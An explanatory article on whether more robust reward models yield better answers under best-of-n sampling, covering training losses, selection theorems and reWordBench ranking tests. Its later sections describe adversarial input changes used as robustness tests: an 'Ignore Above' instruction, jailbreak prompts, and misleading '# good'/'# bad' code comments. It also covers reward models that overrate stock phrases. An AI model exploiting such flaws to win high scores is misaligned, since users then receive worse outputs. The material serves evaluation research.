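# Does a more robust reward model produce better aligned outputs under best-of-n sampling, and what evidence would show it?

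## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and robustness

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. AI developers train reward models on judgments of quality from people or other AI systems, then use the scores wherever asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

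A reward model's score only approximates the quality people want, which researchers call the true reward. For example, many reward models reverse their ranking of two answers when someone rewords or reformats the text without changing its meaning. Researchers have trained reward models to keep the same ranking after such changes, but it is a separate question, and harder to test, whether best-of-n sampling then returns better answers.

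### Training a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then train the network on examples of good and bad answers, which come in two forms.

Some datasets give every answer a rating. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $s$ for its rating and $RM(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

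$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)\sim D}\left[(RM(x,y)-s)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its examples. If raters gave an answer a 4 and the model gives it 2.5, the squared error for that example is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. This is ordinary regression, which *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses. The paper also includes a head-to-head test of a robust reward model under best-of-n sampling.

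Other datasets record only which of two answers somebody preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from a dataset called PRISM. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. A preference pair like this consists of the prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the winner wins:

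$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average of the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

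When both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models with this loss for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of reward models.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score therefore does not change the result. A score of 3 from such a model means nothing on its own. The constant could even differ between prompts, since the two answers always share a prompt.

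Neither loss contains a term about wording. If longer answers happened to win more often in the training data, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, and nothing in training discourages this.

### Best-of-n on a pool of four answers

Suppose the prompt is "How many days does a leap year have?" and n is 4. The base policy, which is the language model that writes the candidates, produces the four answers below, and the reward model scores each one. The scores are made up. The last two columns show them after two kinds of rescaling.

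| Candidate | Score | 2 × score + 10 | $e^{\text{score}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "366." | 1.2 | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| B. "366. The extra day is February 29." | 2.9 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| C. "365, like any other year." | −0.4 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| D. "366. Every fourth year is a leap year, without exception." | 3.1 | 16.2 | 22.2 |

Best-of-4 returns D, which is a poor choice because 1900 was not a leap year and "without exception" is false. B was the best of the four answers, but it lost by 0.2. The natural comparison is with one answer drawn from the base policy without selection, which could have been any of the four.

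*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes each candidate by a proxy score $S_i$ from the reward model and a true utility $R_i$. Best-of-n uses only the proxy scores to choose, returning the candidate with the largest $S_i$ and breaking ties at random. The user receives that candidate's $R_i$.

D wins in every column of the table. That holds for any rescaling that preserves order: if D's score is higher than B's before the rescaling, it is higher afterwards too, so the maximum stays where it was. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, worked out the probability that best-of-n returns a given answer when no two answers share a score. Let $p$ be the chance that the base policy writes the answer in a single try, and $F$ the chance that it writes one with a lower score. Their formula simplifies to

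$$P(\text{return } y) = (F+p)^n - F^n$$

which is the chance that no draw beats $y$, minus the chance that every draw scores below it. The reward model enters only through $F$, and $F$ depends only on the ranking. Take an answer that the base policy writes one time in ten and that the reward model ranks above everything else. Best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time and best-of-64 returns it 99.9% of the time, whether or not it deserves its rank, which is why a large n can do harm when the top of the ranking is wrong.

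Much of the apparent instability in a reward model is therefore harmless under best-of-n sampling. The pick stays the same if a rewording lowers every score in the pool by 2 points, or if A and C swap places at the bottom. Reinforcement learning, the other main use of reward models, is sensitive to the size of the scores, so evidence about robustness in that setting does not necessarily apply to best-of-n.

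A change in one candidate's score relative to another's does matter. Suppose the base policy had phrased D as "Leap years come every fourth year, without exception, and have 366 days", and the reward model gave that version 2.4. The claim and the error are the same, but best-of-n sampling now selects B, so the user sees a different output only because D was phrased differently.

### Robustness, accuracy and sensitivity

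Wu and colleagues define robustness as consistency under changes that keep the meaning. Write $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ for the reworded prompt and answer. An ideal reward model would satisfy $RM(x,y) \approx RM(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$. Exact equivalence is hard to guarantee, though. Ten quotation marks on either side of an answer leave its meaning alone but make it uglier, and a somewhat lower score might be fair. Their main test therefore applies the same kind of change to both answers in a preference pair and asks whether the same answer still comes out ahead:

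$$\mathbb{1}[RM(x,y_w)>RM(x,y_l)] = \mathbb{1}[RM(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_w)>RM(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_l)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The test comes close to measuring what matters for best-of-n, since both depend on how the reward model ranks answers. But the test changes both answers in the same way, whereas the candidates in a pool each have their own wording, as the two versions of D did.

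Wu and colleagues measure robustness using ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. They measure it on the original text and again on the transformed text, and the accuracy drop is the difference in percentage points. The drop is a net figure, so if a rewording turns ten pairs out of a hundred from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the drop is zero even though twenty rankings have changed.

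A small drop in accuracy on reworded pairs does not make a reward model good, since a model that gives every answer the same score would show no drop and still be useless. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has memorized a benchmark and gets 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the reworded ones. Milder versions of both occur in practice. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that watch a recording of a robot and score its progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5. They kept the recording fixed and reworded the goal. When they swapped in synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in only 5% of cases, but its scores were off by one point on average. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller average error of 0.68 points, but it gave contradictory scores to 27% of the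 recordings.

A reward model should also be sensitive, meaning that its score should change when the meaning of the text does. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks about additive models (red, green and blue). Reward models built on the language model LLaMA-7B picked the right answer for a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for an answer 49.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. People scored about 82% on both tasks. Shen and colleagues call this property "consistency", but Wu and colleagues use that word for scores that stay the same when the meaning does.

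*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a blunter check for mathematical reasoning, which pairs each solution with the wrong question, or replaces the numbers in the question with random ones, and measures how much the scores change. A reward model whose scores hardly changed in either case would look very stable, but only because its scores barely depended on the question.

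### What "better aligned" means in these studies

Wu and colleagues count a system's outputs as better aligned when a judge, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prefers them more often. The judge sees a prompt and two answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it prefers one system's answer to the other's. This measure is narrower than the ordinary meaning of alignment, which is that an AI system is honest, safe and does what its developers and users intend. Wu and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and they say that one might add something.

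Other studies check answers more directly. Malik and colleagues had reward models choose among 16 candidates on tasks that include math, coding and factual questions, where most answers can be marked right or wrong. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs best-of-n on general prompts, grade-school math and WildGuardTest, a safety test. These measures are harder to exploit than a judge's preferences, but each covers only one kind of quality.

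A judge's preference can be a poor measure of alignment for several reasons. A judge that does not know the rule about century years may well prefer D for its extra detail. Honesty depends partly on whether a system believes what it writes, which no one can determine from the text alone. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with no explicit safety examples, so a win on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of safety on dangerous ones. Best-of-n also leaves the base policy unchanged. It can only choose among the answers the language model wrote, so if all n are misleading, the user gets a misleading answer.

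### A chain of three links

For a more robust reward model to give better outputs under best-of-n, three things have to be true:

1. The training method makes the reward model more robust.
2. The added robustness changes which candidate the reward model picks.
3. The new pick is better than the old one.

Ranking tests bear on the training method. Wu and colleagues add a penalty to the regression loss, where $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of $y$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty:

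$$\mathbb{E}\left[(RM(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y}))^2\right]$$

The method worked in this sense if the resulting regularized reward model has a smaller accuracy drop than a standard one trained on the same data. However, a model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the penalty perfectly, and only the first term discourages this. Faulty paraphrases also teach the model to ignore real differences. Jeung and colleagues sampled 210 machine-written paraphrases before filtering them, and at least one of two human annotators found a change of meaning in 25.

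To find out whether the picks change, someone has to run both reward models on the same candidate pools and count how often they choose different answers. Ranking tests cannot show this. In the leap-year pool, a second reward model might give 1.0, 2.6, −0.1 and 2.3 to A, B, C and D. No score has moved by more than 0.8, but the pick has changed from D to B. On a pool with a clear favorite, much larger movements could leave the pick unchanged. Wu and colleagues count identical outputs as ties, so their results give some information about how often the picks change. A changed pick does not prove that robustness caused the change, since two standard reward models with different random starting points would also disagree on some pools.

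Telling whether the new pick is better requires a judge or an answer key. A head-to-head experiment tests the whole chain at once, but a win could come from robustness or from some other effect of the extra training. Comparisons across many existing reward models give even weaker evidence about cause. Jeung and colleagues found that models whose scores changed less under rewording picked better recordings out of 20, but those models also differed in size, training and accuracy. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the best-of-16 picks. Their benchmark mostly measures accuracy, so this correlation suggests that a more robust reward model will pick better answers only if it also ranks answers more accurately.

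## Theory: how reward model errors reach the selected output

A reward model's errors matter under best-of-n only when they change which output is selected, and some kinds of error do this far more often than others. This section first uses an invented example to show how much removing noise caused by wording can help. It then uses several theorems about best-of-n to show how much that gain depends on the form of the errors and where they occur.

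### An illustration with normal distributions

Suppose the true quality of the base policy's answers to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, so the average answer has quality 0 and about 2% of answers are better than 2. The reward model's score $S$ is the true quality $R$ plus noise:

$$S = R + tZ$$

Here $Z$ is an independent draw from another standard normal distribution, and $t$ sets the size of the noise. We assume that $Z$ depends only on how the base policy happened to word the answer, which may not hold for real scores.

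A high score can come from a good answer or from lucky wording. Under these assumptions, an answer with score $S$ has an expected quality of $S/(1+t^2)$. The top score among n candidates averages $m\sqrt{1+t^2}$, where $m$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the pick:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

For n = 64, $m$ is about 2.34. Cutting $t$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected quality of the selected output from about 1.66 to about 2.1.

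| Noise $t$ | Ranking accuracy | Rankings that flip after rewording | Quality of best-of-4 | Quality of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 33% | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 20% | 0.92 | 2.10 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.03 | 2.34 |

Reducing noise helps more in a larger pool, with a gain of 0.19 for best-of-4 and 0.44 for best-of-64. The third column gives the share of answer pairs whose order changes when someone rewords both answers, which amounts to drawing new noise for each. At $t=1$ a third of the rankings flip, but the new wordings are no worse than the old ones on average, so ranking accuracy stays at 75%. All three reward models would therefore show no drop in accuracy, although their picks differ greatly.

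*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the same formula from a more general setting. It represents each answer as a list of features with a joint normal distribution. The true reward depends on some of these features, and the reward model also gives weight to others. The selected answer's quality is lower by a fraction $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ than it would be with a perfect reward model, where $t$ is now the ratio of noise to signal. The paper presents this setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

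If the score is $aR + bZ$, the expected quality of the selected output is $m/\sqrt{1+(b/a)^2}$, which depends on the ratio $b/a$. If training halves both $a$ and $b$, the score gaps between paraphrases of an answer also halve, but the same outputs are selected. If training cuts $b$ from 1 to 0.5 and $a$ from 1 to 0.4, those gaps still halve, but the expected quality of the output selected by best-of-64 falls from 1.66 to 1.46. The paraphrase penalty that Wu and colleagues add to their loss could in principle produce either change, since both reduce the penalty.

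### Errors with heavier tails

In the illustration, a larger n always helps because $m$ keeps growing, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. With real reward models, quality often rises and then falls as n grows, as it did in Yu and colleagues' own experiments. The noise in those reward models must have been of a different kind from the noise in the illustration.

Gui and colleagues work out which kinds of noise cause a decline. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers whose score beats a fraction $u$ of the base policy's answers. The expected quality of the pick is then

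$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $nu^{n-1}$ puts nearly all its weight near $u=1$ when n is large. At n = 64, about half of the weight is on the top 1% of scores. Best-of-64 therefore depends mostly on whether the highest-scoring outputs are good, which has little effect on average ranking accuracy.

They then assume that true quality has an upper limit and that the noise does not depend on it. An extremely high score must come from high quality, a large error or both. Under normal noise, very large errors are so rare that high quality remains the more likely source, so the selected outputs keep improving as n grows. If the noise has a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the quality of the selected outputs levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of a Student-t distribution, large errors are common enough that an extreme score is almost uninformative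 about quality, and the average selected output eventually becomes no better than a single random answer. In their simulations, a stronger correlation between score and quality weakened this decline and shifted the n at which it began, but did not prevent it. Robustness training that makes typical errors smaller may therefore not fix this problem if a few large errors remain.

Normally distributed noise can also do harm if it is larger for bad answers than for good ones. Gui and colleagues simulated this case with true quality between −1.73 and 1.73. The quality of the selected answer had clearly declined by n = 512 in four of their six setups, and in the worst it ended up below that of a random answer. In one of the four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that,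 on problems with right and wrong answers, best-of-n can get worse as n grows if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, even when scores are normally distributed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Incorrect answers have a mean score of 0 but a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because the reward model overrates a few confident phrasings. Best-of-2 returns a correct answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a random draw. Best-of-64 does so only 16% of the time, because the highest scores in a large pool mostly belong to incorrect answers. If robustness training reduces the standard deviation for incorrect answers to 1, best-of-2 rises only to 63%, but best-of-64 rises to 92%.

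### A bound on the loss in win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove a result that, unlike these examples, does not assume a particular distribution of scores. They measure a system by its win rate, the chance that its answer has a higher true reward than one random answer from the base policy, counting ties as half a win.

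They measure the reward model's quality in a similar way. For two answers drawn from the base policy, they compare the reward model's ordering with the ordering by true reward. The error for that pair is 1 if the orderings are opposite, ½ if exactly one of them is a tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is the average over all such pairs. When there are no ties, $\varepsilon$ is 1 minus the ranking accuracy on the base policy's own answers, so the first reward model in the first table has $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Doubling all the reward model's scores changes neither $\varepsilon$ nor which answers are picked.

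The theorem compares best-of-n with any other system $\pi^*$ that answers the same prompt. Write $W$ for the win rate and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base policy:

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\text{best-of-}n) \;\lesssim\; n\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term is the cost of the reward model's errors, which grows with n. The second is the cost of drawing too few answers, and it is a measure of coverage, meaning how well the base policy covers the answers that $\pi^*$ gives. It is defined as

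$$\sum_y \max\{0,\; \pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\}$$

The sum is over all possible answers, but only those that $\pi^*$ produces more than $M$ times as often as the base policy add to it. Suppose $\pi^*$ produces one excellent answer half of the time and the base policy produces it 1% of the time. With $M = 20$ the coverage term is $0.5 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.3$, and with $M = 50$ it is 0. A larger n thus helps find rare good answers, but it also creates more chances for reward model errors.

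The proof uses the fact that best-of-n can return an answer only if the base policy writes it in at least one of n tries. If the base policy writes an answer with probability $p$, best-of-n therefore returns it with probability at most $np$, however badly the reward model overrates it. For the answer in the previous section that the base policy writes one time in ten, the limit is 40% at n = 4, and the actual figure was 34%. Since the reward model misorders a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs from the base policy, it misorders at most a share $n\varepsilon$ of pairs in which one answer is a best-of-n pick.

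To compare best-of-n with $\pi^*$, Sriraman and Block first replace $\pi^*$ with the closest system that never writes an answer more than $M$ times as often as the base policy. This costs at most $\mathcal{E}_M$ in win rate, and judging the new system by the reward model's scores instead of the true reward costs at most another $M\varepsilon$. They then imitate this system by drawing n answers from the base policy and accepting each with a suitable probability. The imitation fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n/M$. Best-of-n, which takes the highest score in the pool, scores at least as well as the imitation on the same n answers. The last step goes back from the scores to the true reward and costs at most $n\varepsilon$. The total is

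$$\mathcal{E}_M + (M+n)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/M}$$

and choosing $M = n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives the theorem.

A second measure of how far best-of-n moves away from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over the answers that best-of-n returns. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is at most

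$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula follows from the weight $nu^{n-1}$ above. The average of $\log u$ under that weight is $-1/n$, so the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true divergence is smaller when the base policy often repeats the same answer. The reward model does not appear in the formula. A more robust reward model thus changes which answers best-of-n favors, but the limit on how strongly it favors them stays the same.

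### The matching lower bound

Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method can do much better if all it can do is draw answers from the base policy and look up their scores. For any such method there is a worst case in which its win rate falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least a constant times

$$\inf_M \{\, M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\}$$

Here $\inf_M$ is the smallest value over all choices of $M$. The lower bound matches the upper bound for a well-chosen $n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is optimal in this sense, although the guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large.

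The worst case in the proof is a reward model that gives every answer the same score. A small set of answers, about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the base policy's outputs, is truly better than the rest, and $\pi^*$ writes these answers much more often. The pairwise error is small because most pairs contain no answer from this set. But the scores don't help find the good answers, so the method can do little better than pick at random. As the previous section noted, such a reward model is also perfectly robust.

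### Which errors count

The pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is an average over the base policy's own answers, so under this theorem robustness training helps only if it lowers the error on the kinds of answers in the candidate pool. A base policy that writes clean English will almost never produce an answer full of typos or written in a cipher, so teaching the reward model to rank such answers correctly leaves $\varepsilon$ nearly unchanged unless the training also improves its rankings of ordinary text. Sensitivity to length, lists or sentence order is more likely to matter, because candidates for the same prompt often differ in these ways.

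The effect of reward model errors also depends on which answers they affect, which $\varepsilon$ does not capture. Suppose the reward model in the illustration has no noise, but one answer in a hundred contains a stock phrase that earns the top score whatever the answer's quality. This reward model misorders only about 1% of pairs. But a pool of 64 contains at least one such answer 47% of the time, and best-of-64 then returns an answer of average quality. Overall, the expected quality of the selected answer is 1.23, compared with 1.66 for the noisy reward model, which misorders 25% of pairs. In a pool of 4, the reward model that overrates the phrase does better, with an expected quality of 0.99 compared with 0.73 for the noisy one.

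Gui and colleagues generalize this. If two reward models have the same $Q(u)$ except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, the expected quality of their selected outputs differs by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible quality. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 4% of that range at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64. A robustness method that removes the stock phrase's effect would raise ranking accuracy by one percentage point, which many tests would miss, but it would nearly double the expected quality of best-of-64.

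In practice, a judge often compares outputs with those of a system other than the base policy. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, and the error term grows by a factor of $L$, the largest ratio, over all answers, of the other system's probability of writing an answer to the base policy's. If the other system writes answers that the base policy almost never produces, $L$ is very large and the guarantee is of little use.

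### Direction without size

The bound shows in which direction a lower $\varepsilon$ moves the guarantee, but at realistic error rates it gives no idea of the size of the gain. Gui and colleagues measured ranking accuracies of 74% and 81% for two reward models on a language model's answers to math problems, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is a reasonable figure. For n = 64 the error term is then

$$64 \times 0.2 \times \log 5 \approx 20.6$$

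A win rate is never above 1, so a bound that allows a loss of 20.6 rules out no outcome. The term is already 1.3 at n = 4. For it to fall below 1 at n = 64, $\varepsilon$ would have to be under about 0.26%, which means a ranking accuracy of more than 99.7%. The constant factor that $\lesssim$ hides could change these figures somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion.

The normal-distribution example shows how loose the bound can be. When $t$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the pick's win rate against a random answer rises from about 90% to about 96%, and the error term falls from 22 to 18. The size of the gain in win rate could not be predicted from the bound. The bound is so loose because it must hold even when all the errors fall on the answers best-of-n is most likely to pick, as in the stock-phrase example.

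### Expected reward instead of win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had earlier viewed best-of-n less favorably in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure a system by its expected true reward and the reward model by its average squared error on the base policy's answers, $\varepsilon_{RM}^2$. The gap between best-of-n and a better system has one part that shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{RM}^2}$.

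The second part comes from rare, large overestimates. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except a set of answers that the base policy writes with probability $1/n$, and it overrates those by $\varepsilon_{RM}\sqrt{n}$. The average squared error is $\frac{1}{n}\times n\,\varepsilon_{RM}^2 = \varepsilon_{RM}^2$, as required. A pool of n answers contains at least one of these about 63% of the time, and best-of-n may return it. As n grows, the errors can be rarer and larger for the same average squared error.

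Huang and colleagues show that, even with the best choice of n, the gap can be as large as $\varepsilon_{RM}^{2/3}$. The best possible method has a gap of about $\varepsilon_{RM}$ when the base policy covers the good answers well. For $\varepsilon_{RM} = 0.001$, these gaps are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Their alternative method achieves the smaller gap. It returns only answers that score above a threshold, each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. An answer with an extreme score is therefore more likely than others to be returned, but not certain to be.

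Sriraman and Block do not dispute the proof, but they argue that win rate is often the better measure because developers usually train and evaluate reward models on comparisons between answers, and nobody observes the numerical true reward. The two measures differ on rare answers with extreme rewards. An answer that is slightly worse than its rival and one that is far worse each count as one loss in the win rate, whereas the expected reward also depends on how much worse they are. The examples behind Huang and colleagues' lower bound use rare answers with large rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high expected reward, since the rare answers that the reward model misranks could have arbitrarily high true rewards.

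The choice of measure matters for alignment because win rate doesn't count how much worse the losing answer is. If reward model A picks a slightly duller answer than reward model B on 10% of prompts, but B picks dangerous medical advice on 1% of prompts, B has the higher win rate. Most people would still prefer A, and a measure based on expected reward could reflect this if it gave dangerous advice a low enough value.

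The disagreement disappears for tasks with only right and wrong answers, because expected reward and win rate then rank systems the same way. Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that best-of-n with a suitable n is close to optimal for these tasks. They tested best-of-n and their own method with 8,192 candidates on school math, advanced math and multiple-choice questions. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the base policy's accuracy on school math by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method gained 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were within the margin of error.

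### Choosing at random among the top scorers

The trouble with a large n comes from always taking the single highest score, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers, keeping the top $1/M$ of them by score, and returning one of these at random. With n = 64 and $M = 16$, this means choosing at random among the top four.

No answer can now become much more than $M$ times as likely as under the base policy, however large n is. The bound on the loss in win rate becomes

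$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}$$

up to a constant. The error term no longer grows with n, so drawing more answers cannot make the guarantee worse. The user still has to choose $M$, and a value that is too low wastes good answers.

The idea is older than language-model reward models of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that explores its environment, then goes to a random state among those with a high observed reward. In one of its examples, a robot gets inflated rewards only in the shower. If many other states also have high observed rewards, a random choice among all the high-reward states will probably be a good one. Yu and colleagues instead keep the maximum but subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the base policy's typical output.

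In the stock-phrase example, the top-scorer rule with $M = 16$ and a very large pool returns an answer with the phrase 16% of the time, while plain best-of-n would do so almost every time in a pool that size. The rule's expected quality is 1.71, compared with 1.23 for best-of-64 with the same reward model. But the rule does worse when the errors are ordinary noise. In the first illustration with $t=1$, its expected quality is 1.39, compared with 1.66 for best-of-64. So if a robust reward model beats a standard one at a large n because it no longer overrates a few odd answers, a more careful selection rule may achieve some of that gain with the standard model.

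## Ranking tests: what happens when inputs are reworded

Researchers can test whether a training method makes a reward model more robust using only preference pairs with known winners and a way to reword them, without candidate pools or a judge. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench for this purpose from RewardBench, a widely used set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. RewardBench has four subsets: open-ended conversations (Chat), conversations where the answers differ subtly (Chat Hard), questions of when to refuse a request (Safety), and coding and math (Reasoning). Chat has 358 pairs and Chat Hard has 456, according to *RM-R1* (2025).

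### The 28 transformations

One RewardBench prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better answer is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is three animals instead of two. Wu and colleagues alter pairs like this one in 28 ways.

Nine of the transformations are controlled, meaning that a fixed template or rule changes the input in a way that should preserve its meaning. One of them, Ignore Above, puts the better answer ("Dolphin and shark.") before the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it.

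Ten of the changes are naturalistic, imitating the variation and noise in real text. In one, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases the prompt and answers, so the prompt becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the better answer becomes "Shark and dolphin." Others add typos, or translate the text into Spanish and back five times. These changes can damage the meaning. For example, back-translation turned the worse answer into "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean." Wu and colleagues checked examples by hand and discarded back-translations that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

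The last nine are specific to code, math or safety. In every math pair in RewardBench, the correct solution gives its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution gives it under a heading that reads "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all of these pairs correctly from the format alone. Swap Format exchanges the two formats without changing the mathematics.

The accuracy drop for each transformation covers only the pairs that transformation applies to. When Wu and colleagues average over transformations, they weight every altered pair equally, so a pair altered by a cipher counts as much as a paraphrased one.

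### How existing reward models did

Wu and colleagues tested models that were near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which score each answer separately, and three were generative models, which read both answers and indicate the better one. The team also prompted GPT-4o to compare answers in the same way. The table shows the range of accuracy drops in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain.

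| Transformation | Seven classifiers | Three generative models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.8 to 2.3 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | −6.0 to 16.8 | 2.3 to 5.8 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 7.9 to 15.6 | 9.8 to 14.9 | 7 |
| Swap Format (math) | −0.9 to 22.6 | 5.4 to 14.8 | 19 |
| Ignore Above | 2.7 to 42.8 | 5.1 to 13.8 | 2 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 19.8 to 39.0 | 31.8 to 32.6 | 9 |
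| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 40.2 to 86.0 | 34.8 to 76.2 | 30 |

The most quoted of these results, a fall from over 95% to 73% when the math formats are swapped, comes from one classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Another classifier, internlm2-20b-reward, went from 94.0% to 94.9% on the same test, so the format bias is common but avoidable. Larger models were not reliably better. Jeung and colleagues likewise concluded from their robot recordings that scale alone does not make a reward model robust to paraphrase. They also found that models trained to score such recordings were much more stable than general-purpose ones.

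Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of robustness. Two classifiers from the same family, GRM-Llama3.2-3B and GRM-Llama3-8B, scored 91.8% and 91.9% on those pairs. When Wu and colleagues encoded the prompts in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 65.7% and the larger model's to 27.6%.

The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, but the original scores were close. On the full set of pairs, four of the seven classifiers scored between 91.2% and 92.2%, and first and second place were 0.3 points apart, or about nine pairs, so even a harmless change to the inputs could reverse their order. The collapse of GRM-Llama3-8B is much better evidence that a leaderboard position can mislead.

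The drop in accuracy can be a misleading summary. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70.6% of pairs correctly, and 83.5% after Wu and colleagues appended strings of empty phrases such as "and true is true". The meaningless text changed the model's ranking of at least 12.9% of the pairs, yet its drop was −12.9 points, which would score as better than perfectly robust.

### Rewording the prompt and rewording the answers

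The candidates in a pool all answer the same prompt, so they differ only in their answers. Many reWordBench transformations change only the prompt, including both "Ignore" transformations, both ciphers and four jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give harmful answers. These transformations reveal little about whether a reward model scores two phrasings of the same answer alike. They do matter for best-of-n when users write such prompts. One jailbreak cut a generative model's accuracy on safety pairs from 90.6% to 8.2%.

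In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested changes to prompts and changes to answers separately on 26 reward models. Five changes altered the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random link at the end. The other five altered the answers by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or both translating and formatting them. For each pair of answers, they computed the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigned to the better one, before and after the change.

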